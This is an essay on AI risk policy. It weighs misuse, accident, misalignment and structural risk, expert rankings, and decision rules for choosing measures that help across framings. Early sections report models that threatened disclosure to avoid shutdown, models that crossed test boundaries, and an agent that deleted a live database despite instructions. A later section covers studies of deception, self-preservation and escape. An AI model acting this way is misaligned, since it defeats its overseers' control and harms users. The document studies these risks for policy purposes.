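# Preferring AI risk measures that help whichever source of risk dominates

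## Four sources of AI risk and the dispute over which is greatest

Advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, and many researchers and governments now treat that possibility as a public policy problem. They disagree about where the harm would come from. Some worry most about criminals, terrorists or governments using AI against other people, others about systems that break or that people use carelessly, others about systems that pursue aims of their own, and others about the race between companies and between states. This disagreement matters because a policy designed for one danger may do nothing about another. One proposed response is to prefer measures that would help whichever danger turns out to be the largest.

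### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structure

Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with AI. Since April 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI to imitate the voices of senior American officials, win recipients' trust, and then try to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. The case appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of AI risks by Chinese and foreign researchers.

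An accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system's failure or careless use. In July 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform then hurried to separate its development databases from live ones.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The clearest cases come from experiments. In fictional corporate settings, some models from several companies threatened to disclose sensitive information to try to prevent their own replacement or shutdown. The World Internet Conference also cites models that crossed the boundaries of a test environment and affected real systems, though deciding whether such a case is misalignment or malfunction takes some judgement.

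Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives, competition or the distribution of power, with no single culprit or fault. The usual example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state feels safe because it could retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to process surveillance data and track hidden missiles and submarines, that state might fear losing this ability, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to strike first. This could happen even if every AI system worked as designed and nobody misused one, and the war itself need not involve AI. It is unclear how plausible this scenario is.

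Structural risk, the fourth category, was the last to be named. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that the field's division of risks into misuse and accidents considers only the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system misbehaves. They ask what would have had to be different to prevent the harm. In a case of misuse, it is a malicious person's motive or access, and in an accident, an engineer's patience or competence. In a structural case, changing any one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their historical example is the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On that account, the trains helped to cause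 a war by running as planned, though historians still argue over how much the timetables mattered.

Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divided risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The difference between misalignment and a mistake is whether the AI knows that what it is doing is wrong. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A system is misaligned if it confidently gives its overseers an answer it knows to be wrong. Older writing classes both as accidents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than thirty countries and international bodies helped to guide, groups them in a similar way. Its three categories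 are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and malfunctions include both unreliable output and the loss of human control over AI.

The DeepMind team grouped risks by the remedy they need. The remedies for a hostile user are restricted access and monitoring. For a hostile AI system, they are better oversight in training and limits on what it can reach. Ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, can address mistakes. Structural risks need new norms or institutions, which one developer can hardly supply, so the team left them out of its plan. It left out mistakes too. That is a reasonable division of labour for a company, but it affects the definitions. Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent, so a developer or government that builds a system in order to harm people has no obvious place in the scheme, although this clearly fits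 the broader meaning of misuse.

### Where the categories run together

Suppose two firms are racing to market, and one releases a model before testing it properly. A criminal then uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The criminal's misuse, the firm's carelessness, and the race that made carelessness profitable all contributed to the harm, and no fact about the case makes any one of them "the" source.

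Real cases look like this too. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, as one would expect of an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors while a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit.

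In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that structure is primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. For example, researchers who publish powerful models to build their reputations may put them in the hands of propagandists, which would be misuse with a structural cause. A few scenarios do fall outside the other categories, such as one in which competent, well-meaning firms hand more and more decisions to AI because that is the only way to keep up.

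The word "accident" has also been criticized. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), complained that it makes an obvious and neglected danger sound like bad luck. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" was the one that suggested nobody had done wrong. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, wanted to keep some word for a catastrophe that the people running the system did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that any AI catastrophe must be caused by villains. Krueger partly agreed, but argued that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though competition pushes them in the opposite direction.

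Part of that dispute is about English usage, but the rest matters because the way a risk is labeled tends to determine whose behavior a policy tries to change. One commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing the law's finer grades of fault, which range from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident. These would clarify blame, but the categories could still overlap. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a human criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory. They expect that applying the remedies for each component will still work in such cases. The overlap is a bigger problem for counting how many separate views a measure serves.

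### Three views of where AI is going

People can share these definitions and still disagree about which danger deserves the most attention. Much of that disagreement comes from different views of the technology itself. *Converging Risks*, which the think tank Federation of American Scientists published in May 2026 after workshops with more than 300 participants, sorts these views into three groups.

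The first view is that AI is largely a mirage. Present systems have lasting limits, and investors, companies and commentators have talked themselves into believing otherwise. The dangers are then fraud, wasted capital, the use of systems that do not work, and governments too distracted by imagined futures to deal with these problems. The second view is that AI is a normal technology, powerful in the way steam and electricity were, whose effects arrive over decades as institutions reorganise around it. People who hold this view worry about systems that do well in trials but fail in practice, users who trust them too much, and less skilled attackers gaining new abilities. The third view is that AI is becoming an autonomous power. Systems far more capable than people may come within years, and a system with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut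 down. People who hold this view still care about misuse and accidents, but consider them far less pressing than the chance of losing control altogether.

The first view fits the recent evidence least well. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference reported that AI systems were still improving at many kinds of complex task and that some performed at or above human level on the tests used. But the first view's warnings about fraud and hasty deployment hold even if its forecast is wrong, as the deleted database shows.

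The Federation of American Scientists identifies six disagreements that divide the camps. The most basic is about agency, or who can act. Fear of losing control to a machine looks exaggerated if only people can act, but if an AI system can also be an actor, a policy aimed only at malicious people is incomplete. The camps also differ in their unit of analysis. One participant is looking at test scores, another at a failed government purchase, and a third at hypothetical future systems, and each may be right about their own subject. A closely related disagreement is over the reference class, meaning the past cases from which one forecasts. Someone who starts from cryptocurrency will expect something very different from someone who starts from electricity or the arrival of an alien species.

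The camps also weigh evidence differently. Some analysts extrapolate from the upward trend in test results, while others give more weight to failures in the field and slow adoption by cautious institutions. They disagree about pace, particularly whether frontier research or uptake by the wider economy will be the bottleneck. Finally, they draw on three traditions of work, all called "safety". These focus on faults in complex systems, attackers, and machines that resist control, which correspond closely to accident, misuse and misalignment. None of the three corresponds to structural risk, which supports the complaint that Zwetsloot and Dafoe made in 2019.

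### Why evidence has not settled it

Evidence that could settle the dispute between the camps may come too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their effects is slow to gather and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

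The dilemma affects some sources of risk more than others. There is robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's part in cyberattacks. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. Requiring documented harm therefore biases the dispute towards misuse and accidents from the start.

Loss of control shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would carry over to the real world. They judged the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", which is a grade of its quality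 and direction, not an estimate of probability. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to the real world. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly do so, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would risk letting it escape. The systems studied also dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Sceptics can cite the verdict as a reason to rank loss of control low, while people who consider it a major risk can answer that the evidence would look like this whether or not they were right.

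### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to rank the risks. It reports a Delphi study, in which panelists answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts assessed the risks in their own field from a list of 24. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table gives the five highest scores if nobody takes new measures against AI risk, and its last column relates each risk to the four sources.

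| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Source of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | Misuse, misalignment or accident |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | Structure |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | Misuse |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | Structure |
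| False information, spread inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Accident |

All four sources appear in the top five, and 0.05 of a point separates the first row from the last. A second question asked every expert to pick up to three top concerns from the whole list. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, and 23.5% picked power centralisation, which came second. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the answers show only a weak pattern.

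Even the faint pattern should be read with care, because the severity scores for different risks come from different groups, some as small as 34 people, and specialists may well be most alarmed about the risks they study. The averages also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, more so for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical base rate, than for risks like cybercrime. The World Internet Conference, which gave more weight to harm that has already happened, ranked the risks differently. It considered crime and other misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing now, and called for forward-looking study of catastrophic risks. The ranking therefore depends in part on whether the question is about today or the next five years.

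### Compute

The Federation of American Scientists links each of its three views to particular policies, and it lists compute governance among the priorities that assume the third view. Compute governance means using the supply, location or use of AI chips to observe, steer or restrict what people do with AI. Compute, short for computational resources, means the specialised chips and the processing that developers need to train and run AI systems. The word can also mean the chips alone, or the number of calculations a processor performs, usually counted in floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) per second. Compute is one of the three main ingredients of a leading AI system, together with algorithms and data. Developers use it in training to adjust the strengths of the connections inside a model over a very large set of examples. Running the finished model also takes compute,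 and recent systems use more at that stage because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

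## The argument for giving broadly useful measures extra weight

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, saw compute governance as a way to address several AI risks. In a June 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), the host, Rob Wiblin, sorted AI threats into misalignment, misuse and a speeding-up of history, in which a single year brings more upheaval than institutions can handle. Heim called the speeding-up structural risk. Wiblin guessed that Heim worked mainly on misuse, but Heim disagreed and was "agnostic" about which of these problems the work was for. Heim explained that taking chips away from an actor stops that actor from misusing them. The same actor may also be careless about safety, and so more likely to build a misaligned system, and taking the chips away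 slows the whole process down.

Remarks like this are part of a more general argument that relies on the idea of a framing. A framing is a view about which source of risk matters most, and therefore about what policy should achieve.

1. Nobody knows which source of AI risk is the greatest.
2. Money, attention and political goodwill are limited, so governments and funders must choose between measures.
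3. Some measures would help under several framings.
4. Therefore such measures deserve more weight than their effect under any one framing suggests.

On a modest reading of the conclusion, a measure that slightly lowers the risks of both misuse and misalignment should get credit for both reductions. Few people would object to this, since it only adds up the measure's benefits. On a bolder reading, the measure should also get extra credit, beyond that sum, for its breadth (helping under several framings). The three premises alone do not establish the bolder reading.

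Heim's remark supports only the claim that some measures help under several framings. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, goes further and uses breadth to decide which measures to consider. In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Todd looks for interventions that help, or are at least roughly neutral, "according to many perspectives", and tries to avoid plans that rest on contested positions, such as an indefinite pause or a race to beat China. Among the measures that remain, Todd looks for the most neglected relative to their upside, especially in the most dangerous scenarios.

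The clearest academic statement of the bold reading comes from two philosophers, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?* They discuss "uniform improvements", which lower the risk of an AI takeover without raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, or the other way round. Their candidates include weaker competitive races, risk assessments by outsiders before a system's release, clearer liability, and rules that make providers of computing power check who their customers are. They see "a defeasible but substantive reason to put more weight on such interventions" than on narrow technical ones. (A defeasible reason is one that other considerations can outweigh.)

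In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case for improving decision-making. They want, for example, AI tools that check claims and arguments, and civil servants who can use the strongest models. They find this approach especially promising because it helps with many challenges at once, including "unknown unknown" ones. A count of framings would miss the help with unknown challenges, because nobody has described them yet.

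### What the premises support

The premise about ignorance is fairly secure. Convergence Analysis, an AI scenario research group, points to a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and skilled general forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. They still see some value in forecasting, because trends in computing power and investment carry some information. The premise is about what people know collectively, so someone who is confident that misalignment dwarfs the other dangers may still see little reason to spread effort across them.

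Limited resources can also justify strategies other than favoring broadly useful measures. The World Internet Conference accepts that limited resources force trade-offs, but it would direct resources to the situations with the greatest need, judged by urgency and potential consequences, and revise its priorities as evidence changes. In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe argued that the field needed "a broad and diverse portfolio" of research, policy work and expertise because it was very uncertain which dynamics would matter most. A portfolio can be broad even if each measure in it addresses only one danger. A single broad measure is better only if it costs less than a set of narrow ones, or if the budget is too small to cover every danger separately. Dafoe acknowledged that a portfolio makes choosing harder, since giving some weight to most areas raises many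 more questions than ignoring them.

### Breadth without robustness, and the reverse

A measure is robust if it stays helpful, or at least harmless, even when the framing behind it is wrong. People often confuse robustness with breadth, but a measure can have one without the other.

The coding platform responded to the 2025 deletion by keeping development databases separate from live ones. This protects against accidents but does almost nothing about terrorists or an arms race. The measure is robust, though not broadly useful, because it does no harm if one of those other risks turns out to be the greater danger.

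Suppose a government forbids developers to publish the weights of powerful models (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). Fewer people can misuse the models, and it is easier to ensure that those who deploy them do so safely. The ban helps with both misuse and misalignment, so it has some breadth. But as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, limiting who has powerful AI risks a massive concentration of power, and independent safety researchers lose access to the models. If concentrated power is the main danger, the ban could make matters worse.

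They argue that some alignment research has neither property. Training a system to follow instructions more exactly may make it less likely to pursue its own aims, but it also makes the system more useful to anyone who wants to do harm. They think this is likely true of some influential techniques, though they call the matter speculative.

Some of the support for breadth is at least partly support for robustness. A uniform improvement need only lower one risk and leave the other unchanged, which makes it robust but not necessarily broad. Todd's rule mixes breadth with robustness, because it admits measures that are roughly neutral on many views. A measure's harmlessness is a good reason not to reject it but a weaker reason to prefer it.

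### Five possible reasons for a bonus

Adding up a measure's benefits across framings requires a probability for each framing, and the most obvious reason to go beyond this sum is that those probabilities are unreliable. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on them or on the model that would produce them. Climate economists face the same difficulty, and according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), their most common response is to vary the uncertain assumptions and check whether the result holds. A measure that helps under many framings is more likely to pass this check.

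British pandemic planning shows both the appeal and the limits of favouring broad measures because probabilities are unreliable. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recall in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. This is a good argument against preparing only for the most likely scenario, but the planners were right to expect a pandemic and wrong about its details. A measure meant to cover four sources of risk could be wrong about the details of all four. Distrust of probabilities therefore favours breadth only if people can judge a measure's effect under each framing much better than they can judge how likely each framing is to be right, which is doubtful for systems that do not yet exist.

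Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome may value breadth as insurance, since a broad measure leaves fewer dangers unaddressed. This assumes that the worst outcomes deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them, and that the measure is strong enough to help if one of them occurs. In the climate economists' experience, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad is often too conservative. Concern about the worst case can also favour a narrower measure. When Mengesha and colleagues rated what governments could do in various AI crises, the only capabilities needed only in scenarios threatening humanity's survival were a family of powers to contain AI systems and the computing infrastructure they run on.

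A more practical consideration is that broadly useful measures can attract wider political support, since people with different fears can back the same law without agreeing on a reason for it. This counts in a measure's favour only if its breadth wins more support than opposition. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of preparing for AI failures spread across society, while the burden falls on those who must slow development or pay for standby capacity. Opposition may therefore outweigh support, because the companies bearing that burden may care much more than each beneficiary does.

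Support for a measure must also survive changes of opinion, which can be quick in this field. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. If public fear moves from terrorists to runaway systems, a measure that addresses both might keep its backing. This assumes that people still fear one of the risks it addresses, rather than coming to see AI as mostly hype. Measures can also last too long. A set of American emergency-planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's list of required capabilities long after the threats had changed.

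A government may also value room to change course. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need later. Their case rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will bring a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
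- The capabilities, benefits and risks of such AI, and the best way to handle them, are profoundly uncertain.
- A technology so important to national security will inevitably require some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

In a shorter piece, Bullock (2026) claims that this approach beats the status quo "under most worldviews". Bullock concedes that people who want strict rules now will think it does not go far enough, and that libertarians may see it as handing the government a new hammer, with which it will soon start "hallucinating nails".

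This is a reason to favour broad measures only if they are also easy to adjust. Whistleblower protection fits well because it gives a government information without committing it to a particular response. A worldwide licensing system for large data centres might help under several framings but still be very hard to dismantle. Sarma and colleagues warn that static investments, however sound, will not be enough if AI develops faster than people now expect.

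### How many framings does a measure serve?

How broad a measure seems depends on how the risks are divided. For example, a safety testing programme might catch both careless errors and systems pursuing aims of their own. The older scheme counts misalignment as a kind of accident, so testing helps with one source of risk out of three, as does a measure that only stops criminals. If misalignment is counted separately, testing helps with two sources out of four, and the measure against criminals still helps with one. Testing now seems twice as broad, although it prevents no more harm than before.

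Using probabilities instead of counting framings would remove the problem. If accidents in the older sense make up half of the total risk, they still make up half after being split into categories of 30% and 20%. But distrust of probabilities was a main reason for counting framings.

Mengesha and colleagues met the same difficulty when they counted crisis scenarios. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind the American emergency plans concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat. To limit this bias, the team chose its own scenarios by combining contrasts fixed in advance, such as intended or unintended harm and concentrated or widespread access to AI. This makes the bias easier to see but does not remove it. Two of the team's four classes of threat, biological and cyber, differ in the means of harm but not its source, so a defence against malicious people can score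 in both. The team concedes that without weights "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", while adding weights brings back the need to predict.

The expert survey in the previous section has a similar overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A single measure against that threat could therefore count as addressing two of the five most severe risks.

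Several benefits can also fail together if they depend on the same condition. All three of Heim's benefits require that the actor lack access to the chips. If the actor smuggles chips in or rents computing power abroad, the protections against misuse, misalignment and excessive speed all fail. Three narrow measures that worked in different ways would be less likely to fail at the same time.

How to count therefore depends on why breadth is supposed to matter. Counting groups of people makes sense if the reason is political support, because each group can bring allies. For protection against error, the number of independent ways a measure works matters more, and Heim's example counts once by that standard.

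### Measures that help everywhere, but only a little

A broad measure may also be weak under every framing. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues illustrates this, though weakly, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. When they counted the scenarios in which a capability would help at least moderately without serious side effects, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest. When they counted only the scenarios in which a capability would change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the power to contain a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share.

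The team rightly treats this ranking as tentative, because it rests on so few ratings. The problem with a simple count, however, does not depend on the exact figures. A count gives moderate help the same credit as decisive help, so it favours measures that help somewhat in every case over measures that help a great deal in a few. A large bonus for breadth makes this worse, but a small one is easier to defend because it would mostly decide between measures of similar strength.

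Broad measures may also need narrow ones beside them. In some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no realistic substitute, so lacking any one of those 12 could make the whole response fail. A government that bought only the most widely useful capabilities might get very little benefit from them. Heim made a similar point about compute in 2023, calling it "somewhat of a blunt tool" and "not self-sufficient", and said policymakers must always combine it with other measures.

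## What different decision rules say about breadth

A decision rule is a method for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Some rules reward breadth and others ignore it. An invented example lets us compare them.

Suppose a government has enough money and political goodwill for only one of three equally expensive measures. It could pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended. It could require developers to report serious incidents and dangerous abilities. Or it could restrict advanced chips to a handful of approved companies, which would keep the chips from criminals and careless developers but concentrate access. The table shows how much good each measure would do, on an arbitrary scale, depending on which source of risk turns out to dominate. The numbers are invented, and a negative number means the measure makes things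 worse.

| Measure | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Reporting duty | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chip restriction | 6 | 4 | 6 | −5 |

The reporting duty is both broad and robust. Research does no harm under any framing but helps mainly under one. The chip restriction is broad because it helps under three framings, but it is not robust because it makes things worse if concentrated power is the main danger.

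### Expected value

The standard rule is to choose the measure with the highest expected value. This is the average of a measure's benefits, with each benefit weighted by the probability of the case in which it occurs:

EV = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + p₃b₃ + p₄b₄

Here p₁ is the probability that misuse dominates, and b₁ is the measure's benefit if it does. The other pairs are the same quantities for accidents, misalignment and structure, and the four probabilities add up to 1.

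If each source has a probability of 25%, research has an expected value of (0 + 2 + 10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 3. Reporting also scores 3, and the chip restriction scores 2.75. Research and reporting tie, although reporting helps in four cases and research in only two, because expected value adds nothing for spreading benefits across cases.

Small changes in the probabilities can break the tie. If the other three sources stay equally likely, research overtakes reporting as soon as the probability of misalignment passes 25%. The chip restriction comes first once the probability of structural risk falls below about 21%, with the rest shared equally among the other sources. At 10%, it scores 4.3, compared with 3.6 for research and 3 for reporting.

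Equal probabilities are also not fully neutral, because the result depends on how the sources of risk are divided. Under the older scheme of three sources, each gets a third. Splitting the accident share evenly between ordinary accidents and misalignment lowers both research and the chip restriction to 2 and leaves reporting at 3. Reporting, the broad measure, then wins clearly, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

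Errors in the benefit estimates can matter just as much. If the chip restriction did harm of 3 instead of 5 under structural risk, its expected value at equal probabilities would be 3.25, the highest of any measure.

### Worst cases and regret

Maximin is a rule for people who cannot or will not assign probabilities. They choose the measure whose worst result is best. The worst results are 0 for research, 3 for the reporting duty and −5 for the chip restriction, so people using maximin would choose the reporting duty.

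Reporting ranks first because it has the best worst-case result, which is not quite the same as breadth. A measure worth 6 under three framings and 0 under the fourth would rank no higher than research, since both have a worst result of 0. A weak reporting duty, worth only 1 under every framing, would still rank first.

Maximin can also give a different answer if it is applied to the final outcome instead of the measure's benefit. Suppose that without any new measure the losses would be 20 if misuse dominates, 10 for accidents, 100 for misalignment and 30 for structure. Misalignment is then the worst case whatever the government does, with losses of 90 after research, 94 after the chip restriction and 97 after reporting. Someone who wants to limit the worst loss should therefore choose research. This version of maximin is closer to what people usually mean by guarding against catastrophe,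 and a measure's breadth doesn't affect the choice.

Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between a measure's result and the best result available in the same case. If misuse dominates, the best choice is the chip restriction, worth 6, so a government that chose reporting would have a regret of 6 − 3 = 3.

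| Choice | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment | Structure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Reporting duty | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Chip restriction | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Half research, half reporting | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Among the three single measures, minimax regret favours research, the narrowest. Reporting has a higher maximum regret because it helps much less than research if misalignment turns out to be the problem.

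This rule has the odd feature that adding a measure nobody following it would choose can change which of the others comes first. Suppose an official proposes a fourth measure, worth 10 against misuse and nothing otherwise. The largest regret of research rises to 10, while that of reporting stays at 7, so reporting now comes first. The fourth measure is not chosen, because its own largest regret is 10. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND, lists further faults. When a group uses the rule, a view counts equally however many people hold it, and participants can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to different futures. The rule can also be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters.

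### Dividing the budget

In the last row of the table, the government splits its money between research and reporting. If half the money buys half the benefit, the largest regret falls to 4.5, well below that of any single measure. A portfolio can therefore provide breadth that none of its individual measures has.

The best split of those two measures is 40% research and 60% reporting, which lowers the largest regret to 4.2. If the government can also adopt a fraction of the chip restriction, the best mixture is about 40% research, 33% reporting and 27% chip restriction, with a largest regret of about 3.4. The chip restriction looked worst on its own, but it belongs in the best mixture because it protects most strongly against misuse and the other two measures partly offset its harm. However, it is not clear what adopting 27% of a restriction would mean in practice. A government can fund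 research in almost any amount, but a restriction with many exemptions may fail.

Expected value gives no reason to mix measures as long as benefits rise in proportion to spending. At equal probabilities, half research and half reporting scores 3, the same as either alone. But the first million spent on a problem often achieves more than the tenth. If half the money bought 60% of each measure's benefit, the same mixture would score 3.6. Diminishing returns can justify a broad portfolio even when breadth itself is given no special weight.

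### Belief and plausibility

Some methods for recording how much of a judgement rests on evidence are a middle option between giving a single probability and giving none. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends one of them for questions about AI catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness.

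Suppose someone has seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank, and wants to know the chance of rolling a star. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so the "plausibility" of a star, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6. A person who insists on a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Belief and plausibility differ because of the three unseen sides. If the person saw those sides too, belief, plausibility and probability would all be equal.

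Lohn applies the method to a single question, whether a catastrophe will happen, but the same arithmetic works for the invented example. Suppose the evidence gives 0.1 to misuse, 0.1 to accidents, 0.2 to misalignment and 0.1 to structure, and the remaining 0.5 is ignorance, which might belong to any of the four. The belief that misalignment dominates is then 0.2, and its plausibility is 0.7.

For research, the evidence alone contributes 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.2. The unassigned half adds between 0, if it all belongs to misuse or structure, and 5, if it all belongs to misalignment, so the expected benefit of research lies between 2.2 and 7.2. The chip restriction ranges from −0.8 to 4.7. Reporting has an expected benefit of exactly 3, because it helps equally wherever the unassigned half belongs.

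A cautious person may prefer reporting's certain 3. But the range for research extends much further above 3 than below it, and someone who gives the favourable end a weight of more than 16% should choose research. Ranges like these show how far the scores depend on what isn't known, and let the decision-maker choose how to treat that ignorance. Single probabilities would hide this. If the government divides the unassigned half in proportion to the evidence, misalignment gets 40% and the other sources 20% each. Research then scores 4.4, the chip restriction 3.4 and reporting 3, so the broad measure comes last.

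The method may also clarify disagreements between experts. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, 250 times higher. Mathematically, both groups could have had the same belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group had almost no evidence either way. They would then disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much is unknown. Nobody asked the extra questions needed to check this, and Lohn notes that the groups' stated reasons suggest their beliefs did differ.

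Combining experts' beliefs is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If neither knows what to believe about the remainder, their independent evidence combines to a belief of 0.32 (1 minus 0.85 × 0.80). If both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the combined belief is only 0.03 or 0.042, depending on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. The result can therefore differ up to about tenfold depending on what the experts meant by the remainder. Lohn calls the variety of combination rules an important shortcoming and accepts that probability may sometimes be the best tool. Experts may also be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

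### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making is a procedure for testing plans against many possible futures when people cannot agree on a forecast. Its developers at RAND wanted an alternative to what they call "predict-then-act", in which analysts first settle on the likeliest future and then find the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, warn that this leads to gridlock when people argue over the forecast, and to overconfidence when they accept one that proves wrong. Their procedure starts from a plan and works backwards:

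1. The people involved in the decision define their goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each plan performs under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.
3. Statistical software searches the results for the combinations of conditions in which a plan fails.
4. The participants compare plans, decide whether protection against those failures is worth its cost, and return to the first step with improved plans.

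The procedure changed a water agency's plans in Southern California. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency had adopted a long-term plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and its costs were unacceptably high in nearly 120 of them. The analysts varied six uncertain factors, and the plan failed mainly when three of them were unfavorable together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. Checking the plan every five years and adjusting it when necessary cut failures to about 30 without changing the first steps. The agency also added a few early improvements, which cut failures to 25. Even some constituents who doubted climate change supported the result.

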